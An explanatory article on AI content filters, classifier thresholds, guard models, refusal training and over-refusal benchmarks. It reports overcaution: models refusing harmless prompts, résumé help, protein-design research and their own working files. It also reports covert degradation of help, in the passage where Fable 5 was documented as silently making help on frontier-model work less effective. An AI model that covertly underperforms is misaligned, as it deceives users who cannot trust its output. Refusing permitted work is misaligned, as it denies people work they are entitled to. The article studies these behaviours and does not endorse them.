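# Content filters in generative AI: what they do, what they cannot guarantee, and who answers for errors

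## What a content filter is, and how it differs from a fact check

A content filter is software that scores a prompt or a model's answer for listed kinds of harm, such as hate speech or encouragement of violence, and blocks or flags the text when a score passes a set threshold. Companies that offer chat models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run these filters alongside other safeguards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes output filtering as a layer between the model and the user that inspects answers, and optionally prompts, and blocks or changes any that break a documented policy. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supply some version of it. In a fact check, by contrast, a person or program compares a statement with evidence. The two are easy to confuse, partly because companies discuss both as part of safety.

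Someone has to submit a document that others will rely on, such as a court filing, a scientific paper or a client report. They ask a chat model for a draft with five citations and within a minute get one that is fluent and correctly formatted. Four of the cited works exist, but the fifth is invented, though it has a year and a believable title and authors. No filter reacts, and the person submits the draft without reading it.

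### How the draft comes about

A language model is a very large set of numbers and the code that uses them. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the numbers until the model predicts well how a text continues. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could plausibly continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model produces one of these words, then predicts the next, and so on to the end of the answer. The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. The model keeps no copies of its training texts to consult as it writes.

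A model that has learned the standard form of a citation can produce one for a work that does not exist. The result is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), a guide for judges in England and Wales, public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and the most likely combination of words is not necessarily the most accurate answer. Some products now let the model search the web or a collection of documents first and base its answer on what it finds, which is known as grounding. The model in the example did no such search.

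### The path of a request

The earliest safeguard is built in during training, long before anyone types a request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safeguards staff work with the teams that train the model, so that Claude learns to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code. A refusal is an answer in which the model itself declines all or part of a request. This behaviour comes from the model's own numerical parameters, without a separate program.

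The system instructions, which come next, are text that the company running the product places before the user's conversation. Google Cloud, the Google business that rents out computing power and models, gives the example of using them to keep the model off politics. It also warns that the model can hallucinate or fail to follow them. A company could therefore write "cite only works that exist" at the top of every conversation and still get a citation to a work that doesn't exist.

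A filter may score the user's prompt before the model answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that runs both the prompt and the answer through classification models, which sort text into categories. If the prompt scores too high, the user's application receives an error instead of an answer. In Google Cloud's service, the filters that customers can adjust act only on answers, while a fixed filter rejects prompts with prohibited content, chiefly child sexual abuse material.

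The filter on the answer is the last safeguard before the user sees anything. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* compares the filters to a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behavior. When a filter blocks an answer, it removes the text and gives the model no feedback. OpenAI can return scores for the prompt and the answer along with the answer itself, and lets the application's developer decide how to use the scores. Anthropic's classifiers go further than either because they can redirect an answer by triggering extra instructions to the model mid-conversation. In a narrow set of cases, they stop the answer altogether.

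When a model acts as an agent, using other software to carry out a task, there are more places to check. Microsoft offers filters on what the agent sends to a tool and on what the tool sends back. Companies also look for misuse after the fact. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection as a separate layer, alongside trained refusals and classifiers. Even with these measures, a filter may not run. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the developer has to check the results for an error message.

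The request for a draft with five citations passes through all of these stages. It does not trigger a refusal, and neither the prompt nor the answer contains anything a harm classifier is designed to detect. The fifth citation can therefore reach the user even when every safeguard works as intended.

### Harmful, false and unchecked

A content filter assesses only whether a text is harmful. Whether the text is true and whether anyone has checked it are separate questions.

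Neither OpenAI's moderation models nor Google Cloud's adjustable filters have a category for false statements. OpenAI's models sort content into thirteen categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subdivisions for the more serious forms. Google Cloud's filters have four: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example for its category of illicit acts, and advice on shoplifting belongs there whether or not it would work. Microsoft offers a filter that removes information identifying a particular person, and such information, a home address for example, can do more damage when it is correct.

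Harm and falsehood can therefore occur together, separately or not at all:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Working instructions for stealing from a shop | A post claiming that an ethnic minority is poisoning the town's wells |
| **Harmless** | "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level" | The fifth citation in the draft |

A perfect content filter would block everything in the top row and pass everything in the bottom row. Shoplifting instructions would still pass a perfect fact check if they were accurate, as would the rest of the left-hand column, and only the right-hand column would be rejected.

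"Harmless" here means only that the text falls under none of the listed kinds of harm. Such text can still hurt people. A wrong dose in an answer about a child's fever medicine could cause serious injury, yet it matches none of OpenAI's thirteen categories. An invented citation can cost a client money. These harms occur when somebody believes the text and acts on it, and a classifier that looks for threats or sexual content cannot detect them.

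The companies make the same distinction in their own documents, though not always in the same words. In its guidance for developers, Google defines safety as a model's ability to avoid harming its users, with toxic language and stereotypes as examples. For factual errors, it recommends grounding the answer in Google Search instead. Researchers have also tended to study the two problems separately. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) uses "content safety" to cover both, but describes one line of work that trains models to refuse unsafe requests and filters toxic output, and another that targets hallucination.

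Some content filters do check facts to a limited extent. Microsoft's filtering system has an optional "groundedness" detector, which flags statements in an answer that are not supported by source documents the user supplied. This is closer to a fact check than to a harm filter, although Microsoft offers it alongside its filters for hate and violence. It needs documents to compare the answer with, and the person in the example supplied none. Google Cloud suggests using a second Gemini model as a filter, and lists hallucinations among the things it can guard against. A product with "filter" or "guardrail" in its name may therefore include some check on facts, but a buyer can only tell by looking at which checks are switched on.

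Adding "false" to the list of harms would be a much larger step than adding another kind of abuse. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide, for each output, whether the policy forbids it. A fixed list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on all false statements does not, because no algorithm can decide the truth of every statement even in arithmetic. The proof does not estimate how often a filter will err in ordinary use. It also does not excuse the fifth citation in the example, because a finite search can settle whether a particular work appears in a particular catalogue, and nobody ran that search.

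The third question is what people did with the text. Nobody checked any of the draft's five citations, and the submitter was lucky that four were genuine. A check would mean finding each work and reading enough of it to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises judges that they may ask people who represent themselves and seem to have used a chatbot what checks for accuracy they have made, if any. A signature at the end of the process does not show what was checked. Amer and colleagues similarly argue that, for AI systems in general, a human approval step alone is not responsible oversight, and that the people who answer for a system need the information, time and authority to challenge what it produces.

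### Two meanings of "calibrate"

The word "calibrate" causes some of the confusion between filtering and accuracy, because engineers use it for both. Calibrating a filter means setting how strict it is, which changes how much harmless text it stops and how much harmful text it lets through. OpenAI uses the word this way when it promises to "keep calibrating these safeguards" so that they interrupt legitimate work less often, and when it warns developers that rules built on its moderation scores may need recalibration after an update.

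The second sense is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model attaches 80 percent confidence to each of a hundred answers and about eighty are correct, its confidence is well calibrated at that level. If only fifty are correct, it is overconfident. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* lists overconfidence among the limitations of generative models in unusual situations. A company can make its filter stricter without improving this match. It is clearer to call the first sense a filter's threshold and the second confidence calibration.

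"Confidence" is used in the same two ways. OpenAI describes each moderation score as the model's confidence that a text contains a certain kind of content. A violence score close to zero on the five-citation draft means the classifier detected almost no sign of violence. The score does not measure whether the cited works exist.

### The people and companies involved

A submission is a document given to a person or body that will rely on it. The submitter is the person who signs it or hands it in, even if someone else typed the prompt. The provider is the company that makes the model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, names OpenAI Ireland Ltd as the provider. The deployer is the organisation that offers the model to users in a product, such as a software firm that builds a research assistant for lawyers on another company's model. Ansari notes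 that the developer, the deployer and the user are generally different parties. The roles can overlap, as when OpenAI offers its own models to the public in ChatGPT.

Being accountable for an error means having to explain it and bear its consequences, while being liable means being legally bound to pay for the harm or remedy it. A scientist who has to retract a paper because of the fifth citation is accountable for it but may not owe anyone money. Several parties can also be responsible at once. Google tells developers that, as owners of the application, they are responsible for its safe use, while the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary holds lawyers responsible for the material they put before a court. If the person in the example is a lawyer who used another firm's research assistant, both statements apply to the same invented citation.

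## How a filter scores text and decides what to block

When a content filter runs as a separate program, a company chooses which categories of harm it covers, how it scores text, what score triggers an action and what that action is. Companies choose differently, so a message that Microsoft's filter blocks may pass Google's.

### From category to action

Engineers train a classifier on texts labeled harmful or harmless until it can label new ones. Microsoft's classifiers grade a text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories, which are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In the examples the company publishes for each grade, "Thanks, I had a blast!" is safe under violence, while a plan to phone in a bomb threat to a hospital is high. A request for advice from someone struggling after a friend's suicide is low under self-harm, so it still reaches the model at Microsoft's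 default setting.

A score can measure how likely a text is to be harmful or how serious the harm would be. In an example from Google's developer guide *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" may have a higher probability of being unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" describes more severe harm. The Gemini API, which developers use to send requests to Google's models, blocks text based only on probability. Google Cloud calculates both scores, each between 0 and 1, and its default method blocks an answer if either score reaches the customer's threshold.

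One of Google Cloud's code samples shows how a filter scores and blocks text. The developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With the filter at its strictest setting, the sample returns an empty answer. Its harassment scores are 0.72 for probability and 0.31 for severity. Google Cloud ranks both as medium, and the strictest setting blocks anything ranked low or higher. The probabilities for the other three categories are close to zero. At the most lenient setting, which blocks only high scores, the user would have received the five insults. The block looks like a false positive, meaning that the filter blocked harmless text, because Google Cloud defines harassment as abusive comments about another individual and the universe is not an individual.

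Services also differ in how they handle text that scores above the threshold. Microsoft blocks the text and names the category in its error message. OpenAI returns a yes-or-no flag for each category along with the scores and leaves the decision to the developer. It warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. Chat applications often show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but OpenAI's scores arrive only when the answer is complete. A developer who wants to block on those scores has to hold back the whole answer until they arrive.

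According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops an answer midway, the application receives any text the model had already produced, a note that the answer ended in a refusal, and the policy area concerned, such as cybersecurity. The interruption counts as a successful response, so a developer who watches only for errors will miss it. The refusals continue until the developer removes or rephrases the message that set off the classifier. Anthropic's system reports these interruptions separately from refusals that the model writes itself, which look like any other answer.

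Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six Claude models with such classifiers and explains how an application can send a refused request to another Claude model. For example, a suspicious cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5 may go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A user can therefore set one off with text somebody else wrote.

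Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, that the system would detect requests about developing frontier language models and make its help less effective without notifying the user. After what the blogger Simon Willison called "a huge outcry", Anthropic apologised and made flagged requests switch visibly to Opus 4.8.

### What customers can change

The four companies give their business customers different amounts of control, and each states some limits on what its filter covers.

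| | Standard setting | What customers can change | A stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Blocks medium and high severity in prompts and answers | The threshold in each category | Tested in eight languages; accuracy may vary in others |
| Google, Gemini API | Adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | The threshold in each category, but not the block on content that endangers children | Blocks on probability, not on severity |
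| OpenAI | Returns scores on request and blocks nothing itself | The developer writes the blocking rule | No audio; seven of the thirteen categories cover text only |
| Anthropic | Classifiers run on listed models | What happens after a refusal, such as a retry on another model | Classifiers cover a few subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology |

Google leaves Gemini's adjustable filters off unless the developer turns them on, so an application built on Gemini may run with none of them. Google's reason is that the model is safe enough by itself for most uses. In early 2025, Microsoft let customers change the filter thresholds freely but required its approval to turn the filters off. People who do legitimate defensive security work can apply for a different kind of exemption through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

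Some gaps are easy to overlook because the filter still returns a normal-looking result. OpenAI's classifier gives an image sent without text a score of 0 for hate, harassment and the other text-only categories because it does not check images for them. Google Cloud warned in September 2025 that its safety classifiers do not run when a prompt or answer exceeds the model's length limit.

Default settings can also block ordinary work. Microsoft's definitions rate historical references to genocide and the Holocaust, even without endorsement, as medium-severity violence. Its standard threshold blocks medium-severity content, so a pupil's history essay could trigger the filter. But the same definitions list history among the safe contexts for words related to violence, so it is hard to predict how the classifier will rate a particular essay. Microsoft suggests that customers with educational,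 medical or creative material consider a custom policy.

### A million messages

Suppose users send 1,000,000 messages to a chat model, and 5,000 of them are harmful. With a strict threshold, the filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. With a laxer threshold, the same filter catches 85% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Strict threshold | Lax threshold |
|---|---|---|
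| Harmful messages blocked | 4,750 | 4,250 |
| Harmful messages let through (false negatives) | 250 | 750 |
| Harmless messages blocked (false positives) | 4,975 | 995 |
| Share of all blocked messages that are harmless | 51% | 19% |

At the strict threshold, the filter wrongly blocks only one harmless message in 200, yet more than half of the messages it blocks are harmless, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. The share of blocks that are mistakes grows as harmful messages become rarer. If only 500 of the million messages were harmful, the filter would block 475 of them at the same threshold, along with about 5,000 harmless ones, and 91% of the blocks would be mistakes.

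Moving from the strict threshold to the lax one lets through 3,980 more harmless messages and 500 more harmful ones, a ratio of about eight to one. The strict threshold is the better choice if one missed message does more than eight times as much damage as one wrongful block. That seems unlikely for rude language, but for help with a biological weapon, a company might accept thousands of wrongful blocks to stop a single message. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

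A threshold can avoid both kinds of error only if every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one. Suppose a murder scene in a novel scores 0.7 for violence and a real threat scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both texts, a threshold of 0.8 lets both through, and a threshold of 0.65 blocks only the murder scene. Where scores overlap like this, a company can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but it needs a better classifier to reduce both.

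Engineers measure the overlap with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. In the example, the strict threshold has 49% precision and 95% recall, and the lax one has 81% precision and 85% recall. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 when the scores perfectly separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

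OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports values for this area from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment, with 0.875 for violence and 0.790 for hate. The scores of harmful and harmless texts therefore overlap in every category. OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024, and the area depends partly on how common harmful texts are in the test material, so the figures do not translate directly into error rates for a live application.

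### Guard models and Constitutional Classifiers

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained further to classify text. It receives a text and a list of harm categories, and outputs a short verdict, such as "unsafe" and the name of a category. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses fourteen categories based on the company's usage policy, including privacy and intellectual property. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for texts whose safety depends on the context or on the operator's policy. Operators can make the filter stricter by treating "controversial" as unsafe, or looser by treating it as safe.

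Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are also built from language models. The name comes from the constitution, a written set of rules that developers use to generate artificial training examples. The versions Anthropic has tested most publicly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes this as a narrow category and says the filters can still block legitimate requests.

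*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced the first version, reports a test on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The share of refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's web page on the work, the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. A sample of 5,000 is too small to measure such a low rate precisely, so the true increase could have been smaller or larger.

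The successor uses much less compute because most messages get only a quick check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. The first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second, which is more accurate but needs more compute, and which makes the decision. The first classifier blocks nothing by itself, so it can be oversensitive. In one version, about 10% of the traffic went on to the second stage.

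The quick check needs even less computing in the final version because it uses a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chat model has already calculated while processing the text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing for the whole system.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic in a trial that recorded its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, compared with 0.38%, or 3,800 per million, for the first version. Some of those 500 may really have been about weapons, so the system would wrongly block at most 500 exchanges per million. Both rates concern a subject that very few people ask about in earnest, so they are of little use for predicting how a filter for insults or sexual content would perform.

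The team's experiments also show how developers choose a threshold in practice. For several versions, the team chose an acceptable refusal rate, 0.1% on a public collection of real conversations called WildChat, and set the threshold to match. They then measured how much protection remained. This means a company using this method chooses its refusal rate before it knows how many harmful messages it will miss.

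### Errors on real and specialised text

Filters disagree on what is harmful. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guard models, and four filters of the kind developers use to clean training data, on about 308,000 English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which comes from academic researchers, reached 0.60. Llama Guard 3 agreed less with both, scoring 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

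Much of the disagreement between guard models comes from differences in their lists of harms. Among the sentences that all four training-data filters had passed, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" labels were for intellectual property or privacy. Three quarters of MD-Judge's were for representation and toxicity, and nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's were for politically sensitive topics. Two guard models can therefore give the same sentence opposite labels, even when each label is correct under that model's own list.

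The audit also found large differences in how often the guard models flagged sentences about different groups. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 30.1% and 19.4%, and the other two guard models showed gaps in the same direction. These rates are high partly because every sentence in this comparison had already triggered at least one of the training-data filters. Some of the gap may come from the sentences themselves, since a plain list of sexual words matched 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Whatever the cause, an organisation that writes about transgender health will have more of its text blocked.

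Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. One flagged sentence described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which Qwen3Guard had marked as controversial under "unethical acts". The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, and they asked whether to remove a text from training data, not whether to show it to a user, so the 91.3% is not a false-positive rate for chat. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences, so a filter's measured error depends partly on whose judgment the researchers use.

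False negatives attract less attention because users rarely report harmful answers they asked for. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in finance, medicine and law, using 2,275 test items, many of which hide the harm in technical language. One prompt asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. Concealing it can mislead investors, but a general filter is unlikely to flag the word.

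The researchers scored each filter with F1, an average of precision and recall that is low whenever either is low. A perfect filter scores 100. In the million-message example, the strict threshold would score 65 and the lax one 83.

| Filter | Prompts in finance, medicine and law | Average on six general test sets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5 | 36.7 |
| Microsoft Azure | 14.1 | 48.1 |
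| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 78.9 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 85.7 |

ExpGuard is Choi and colleagues' own guard model, and WildGuard is an earlier one. A score of 0.5 means OpenAI's classifier caught almost none of the harmful prompts in the specialised test, partly because the researchers count fraud and unqualified professional advice as harms and OpenAI has no separate category for either. Some of their labels are also open to dispute. For example, they classify as harmful a question about how to make a risk-free profit by betting with several bookmakers, while noting that the practice is not always illegal.

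ExpGuard had an advantage too, because its training examples came from much the same process as the test. When the researchers left the specialised examples out of its training, its score fell to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's. This suggests that a bank or hospital needs a guard model trained on examples from its own field, and that a general filter may miss most harmful requests written in professional language.

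A filter's accuracy also depends on where it sits in the process. One that reads only the prompt must allow or block a request before the model has answered. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and found that prompt filters blocked many requests the model would have answered harmlessly, for instance with a warning. Their alternative uses the model's internal state to predict whether its answer will be harmful. In their experiments, it stopped about as much harmful content as existing methods while wrongly blocking far fewer requests. Determined users sometimes get past filters of every kind.

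Mujtaba (2026), a Microsoft customer, reported on a support forum that harmless prompts kept failing even after he had set the violence and self-harm filters to block only high-severity content. Varshney (2025), a moderator for Microsoft, had told another customer on the same forum that the default filters can block legitimate text, especially if it contains personal information or data that looks sensitive. She advised creating a custom filter with different severity levels.

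Claude Fable 5 drew many complaints soon after its launch. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a user says the classifier switched him to another model at the start of nearly every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". Another user could not get help editing a résumé for a job in application security. These complaints don't measure how often the filter errs, because people who have no trouble don't file them, but they are consistent with Anthropic's account of an unusually large safety margin. In August 2026 the company moved the classifier's boundary for biology, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the classifier now stops far fewer harmless questions than at launch. It still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless and sends them to a less capable model.

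## How training makes a model refuse or answer cautiously

A model's own refusals come from its training. After the model has learned to continue ordinary text, developers use example answers, ratings and written rules to teach it when and how to refuse.

### Examples, ratings and written rules

Developers first collect prompts, pair each with a suitable answer, and adjust the model until it produces similar answers. For safety, they pair harmful requests with polite refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the 2023 study *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* first showed that adding such pairs makes a model much safer without reducing its general ability.

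The pairs also affect prompts that nobody meant to restrict. Training a model to give a certain answer to one prompt makes that answer more likely for related prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. Because a programmer's question about killing a frozen program resembles a question about killing a person, training the model to refuse the question about the person also makes it more likely to refuse the programmer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that in its experiments, the probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

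Next, people or another AI model compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers can train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chat model so that its answers get high predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a second model, by adjusting the chat model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Either way, the chat model picks up whatever the raters tend to prefer, including a tone of voice.

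Written rules give the raters and the model a common standard. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which is separate from the rules behind its Constitutional Classifiers. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and an AI model then does much of the rating.

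*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method for training its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers add the relevant rules to a prompt and instruct a model to consult them. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a second model filters out unsafe answers. Engineers then train the chat model on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to reason about the rules without needing a copy of them in every conversation.

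### From refusals to safe completions

Before GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI trained its models to either comply fully with a request or refuse it. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two prompts about setting off a small firework charge from a distance. Both ask for the same technical values, but one opens with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", a pyrogen being a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 refused that prompt in one sentence and answered the other in full.

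The replacement, safe completions, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intention. Engineers first train the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. The model then practises on safety-related prompts, and two grading models score each answer from 0 to 1. One score is for safety, meaning how well the answer follows OpenAI's content policy. The other is for helpfulness, and an answer can earn it by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two:

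reward = helpfulness × safety

A user might ask, "Which cleaning products make a poisonous gas when mixed, and how much gas do they make?" The user may be sorting out a bathroom cupboard or planning to hurt someone. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | What it gives | What it withholds | Helpfulness × safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One sentence declining to help | Everything, including the warning not to mix bleach with other cleaners | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
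| Partial answer | The products to keep apart, the symptoms of exposure, what to do after an accident | Quantities and the conditions that produce the most gas | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Full answer | All of the above, with quantities and conditions | Nothing | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |

Yes-or-no training allows only the responses in the first and last rows, but under the new reward the partial answer scores highest. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no usable instructions. If the user states a clear intention to harm someone, the model should refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

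Neither score directly measures accuracy. Suppose the partial answer lists bleach and vinegar as a safe combination, although mixing them releases chlorine gas. The safety score could stay at 1, because the mistake does not help anyone plan a crime. The helpfulness score would fall only if the grading model detected the error.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. They compared two experimental models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. An AI grader marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

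In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose. Safety on other prompts stayed about the same, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts, which ask for help with wrongdoing. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a concrete alternative scores 3, so a model scores higher if it explains its refusal. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, safety rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

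The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

OpenAI also hired outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. OpenAI designed and ran the study, but the reviewers applied their own standards. They rated safety, helpfulness and the balance between them, but did not rate factual accuracy separately.

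OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report that accompanied the model, repeats these findings. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at "safely completing unsafe requests" and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. The models still refuse some requests outright. On tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) combines the two approaches: the model still refuses, but is steered to add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

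### Harmless requests that models refuse

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. Developers have to measure it alongside harmful answers because, as OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out, a model can be safe by refusing everything.

The first test dedicated to needless refusals, XSTest (2023), has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench (2024) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that the safer ones also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

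Recent models get nearly perfect scores on XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran it in August 2026, along with a harder selection from OR-Bench and a newer collection, FalseReject. An answer counted as a refusal only when two AI judges from other companies agreed that it was one. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused in its own words.

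| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

The table leaves out requests that a separate classifier blocked, which matters most for Opus 5. Anthropic's classifier blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 13.0% of the FalseReject prompts. A user would have seen Opus 5 fail to answer 23.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and the classifier caused nearly three quarters of those failures. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That description fits the model's own refusals much better than the total including the classifier's blocks.

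These percentages are far higher than an ordinary user would see, since the benchmarks consist of prompts chosen to provoke mistakes. The results also depend on how researchers count refusals. When Jordan searched for standard refusal phrases instead of using judges, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate over the whole collection, harmful prompts included, was 32.8% rather than 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway.

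Specialists can have a very different experience from the average user. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 requests about protein design to 19 models in May 2026. The requests came in sets of three that shared a research task but had different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a tightly regulated germ or toxin. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged across the models from under 1% to about 95%. Anthropic's models refused often, but nearly all their refusals had the same standard form, so the researchers attribute them more to the service they used to access the models than to the models themselves.

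A low refusal rate did not prove good judgment, since three models refused only one in 75 attempts at a separate set of plainly harmful requests. Weidener and colleagues therefore also scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate for the harmless targets from its refusal rate for the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. The score treats refusing the most dangerous targets as correct, which is debatable because a protein that binds to a toxin could be used to detect or neutralise it.

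Half of the 18 leading models in the study also gave hedged, incomplete help with the riskiest targets, which a count of refusals would not show. Such an answer can be harder for a researcher to deal with than a refusal, because it may not be obvious what the model left out.

When a model works as an agent, one refusal can halt the whole job. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of AI agents on machine-learning research, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for untrusted code and refused to edit them. The researchers added a note to the instructions saying the files belonged to the agent, but the model still refused in one run. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

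More recent Claude models have also refused other research tasks. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate a computer environment in text, Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Opus 5 refused 64%. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each refused about 41%. Almost all the refusals cited restrictions on cybersecurity content.

A trivial change in wording can determine whether a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a study that asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Opus 5 refused none of the study's questions. The researchers had to leave Opus 5.5 out of their analysis, and could not find the cause of its refusals because they came with no explanation.

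### Cautious wording

Phrases such as "this is not medical advice" and "consult a professional" also come from training. They appear in the example answers used to train the model, and raters may have preferred answers that included them. OpenAI's helpfulness scale scores general safety advice higher than a bare refusal, so a model can be rewarded for cautious advice even if it hasn't looked anything up.

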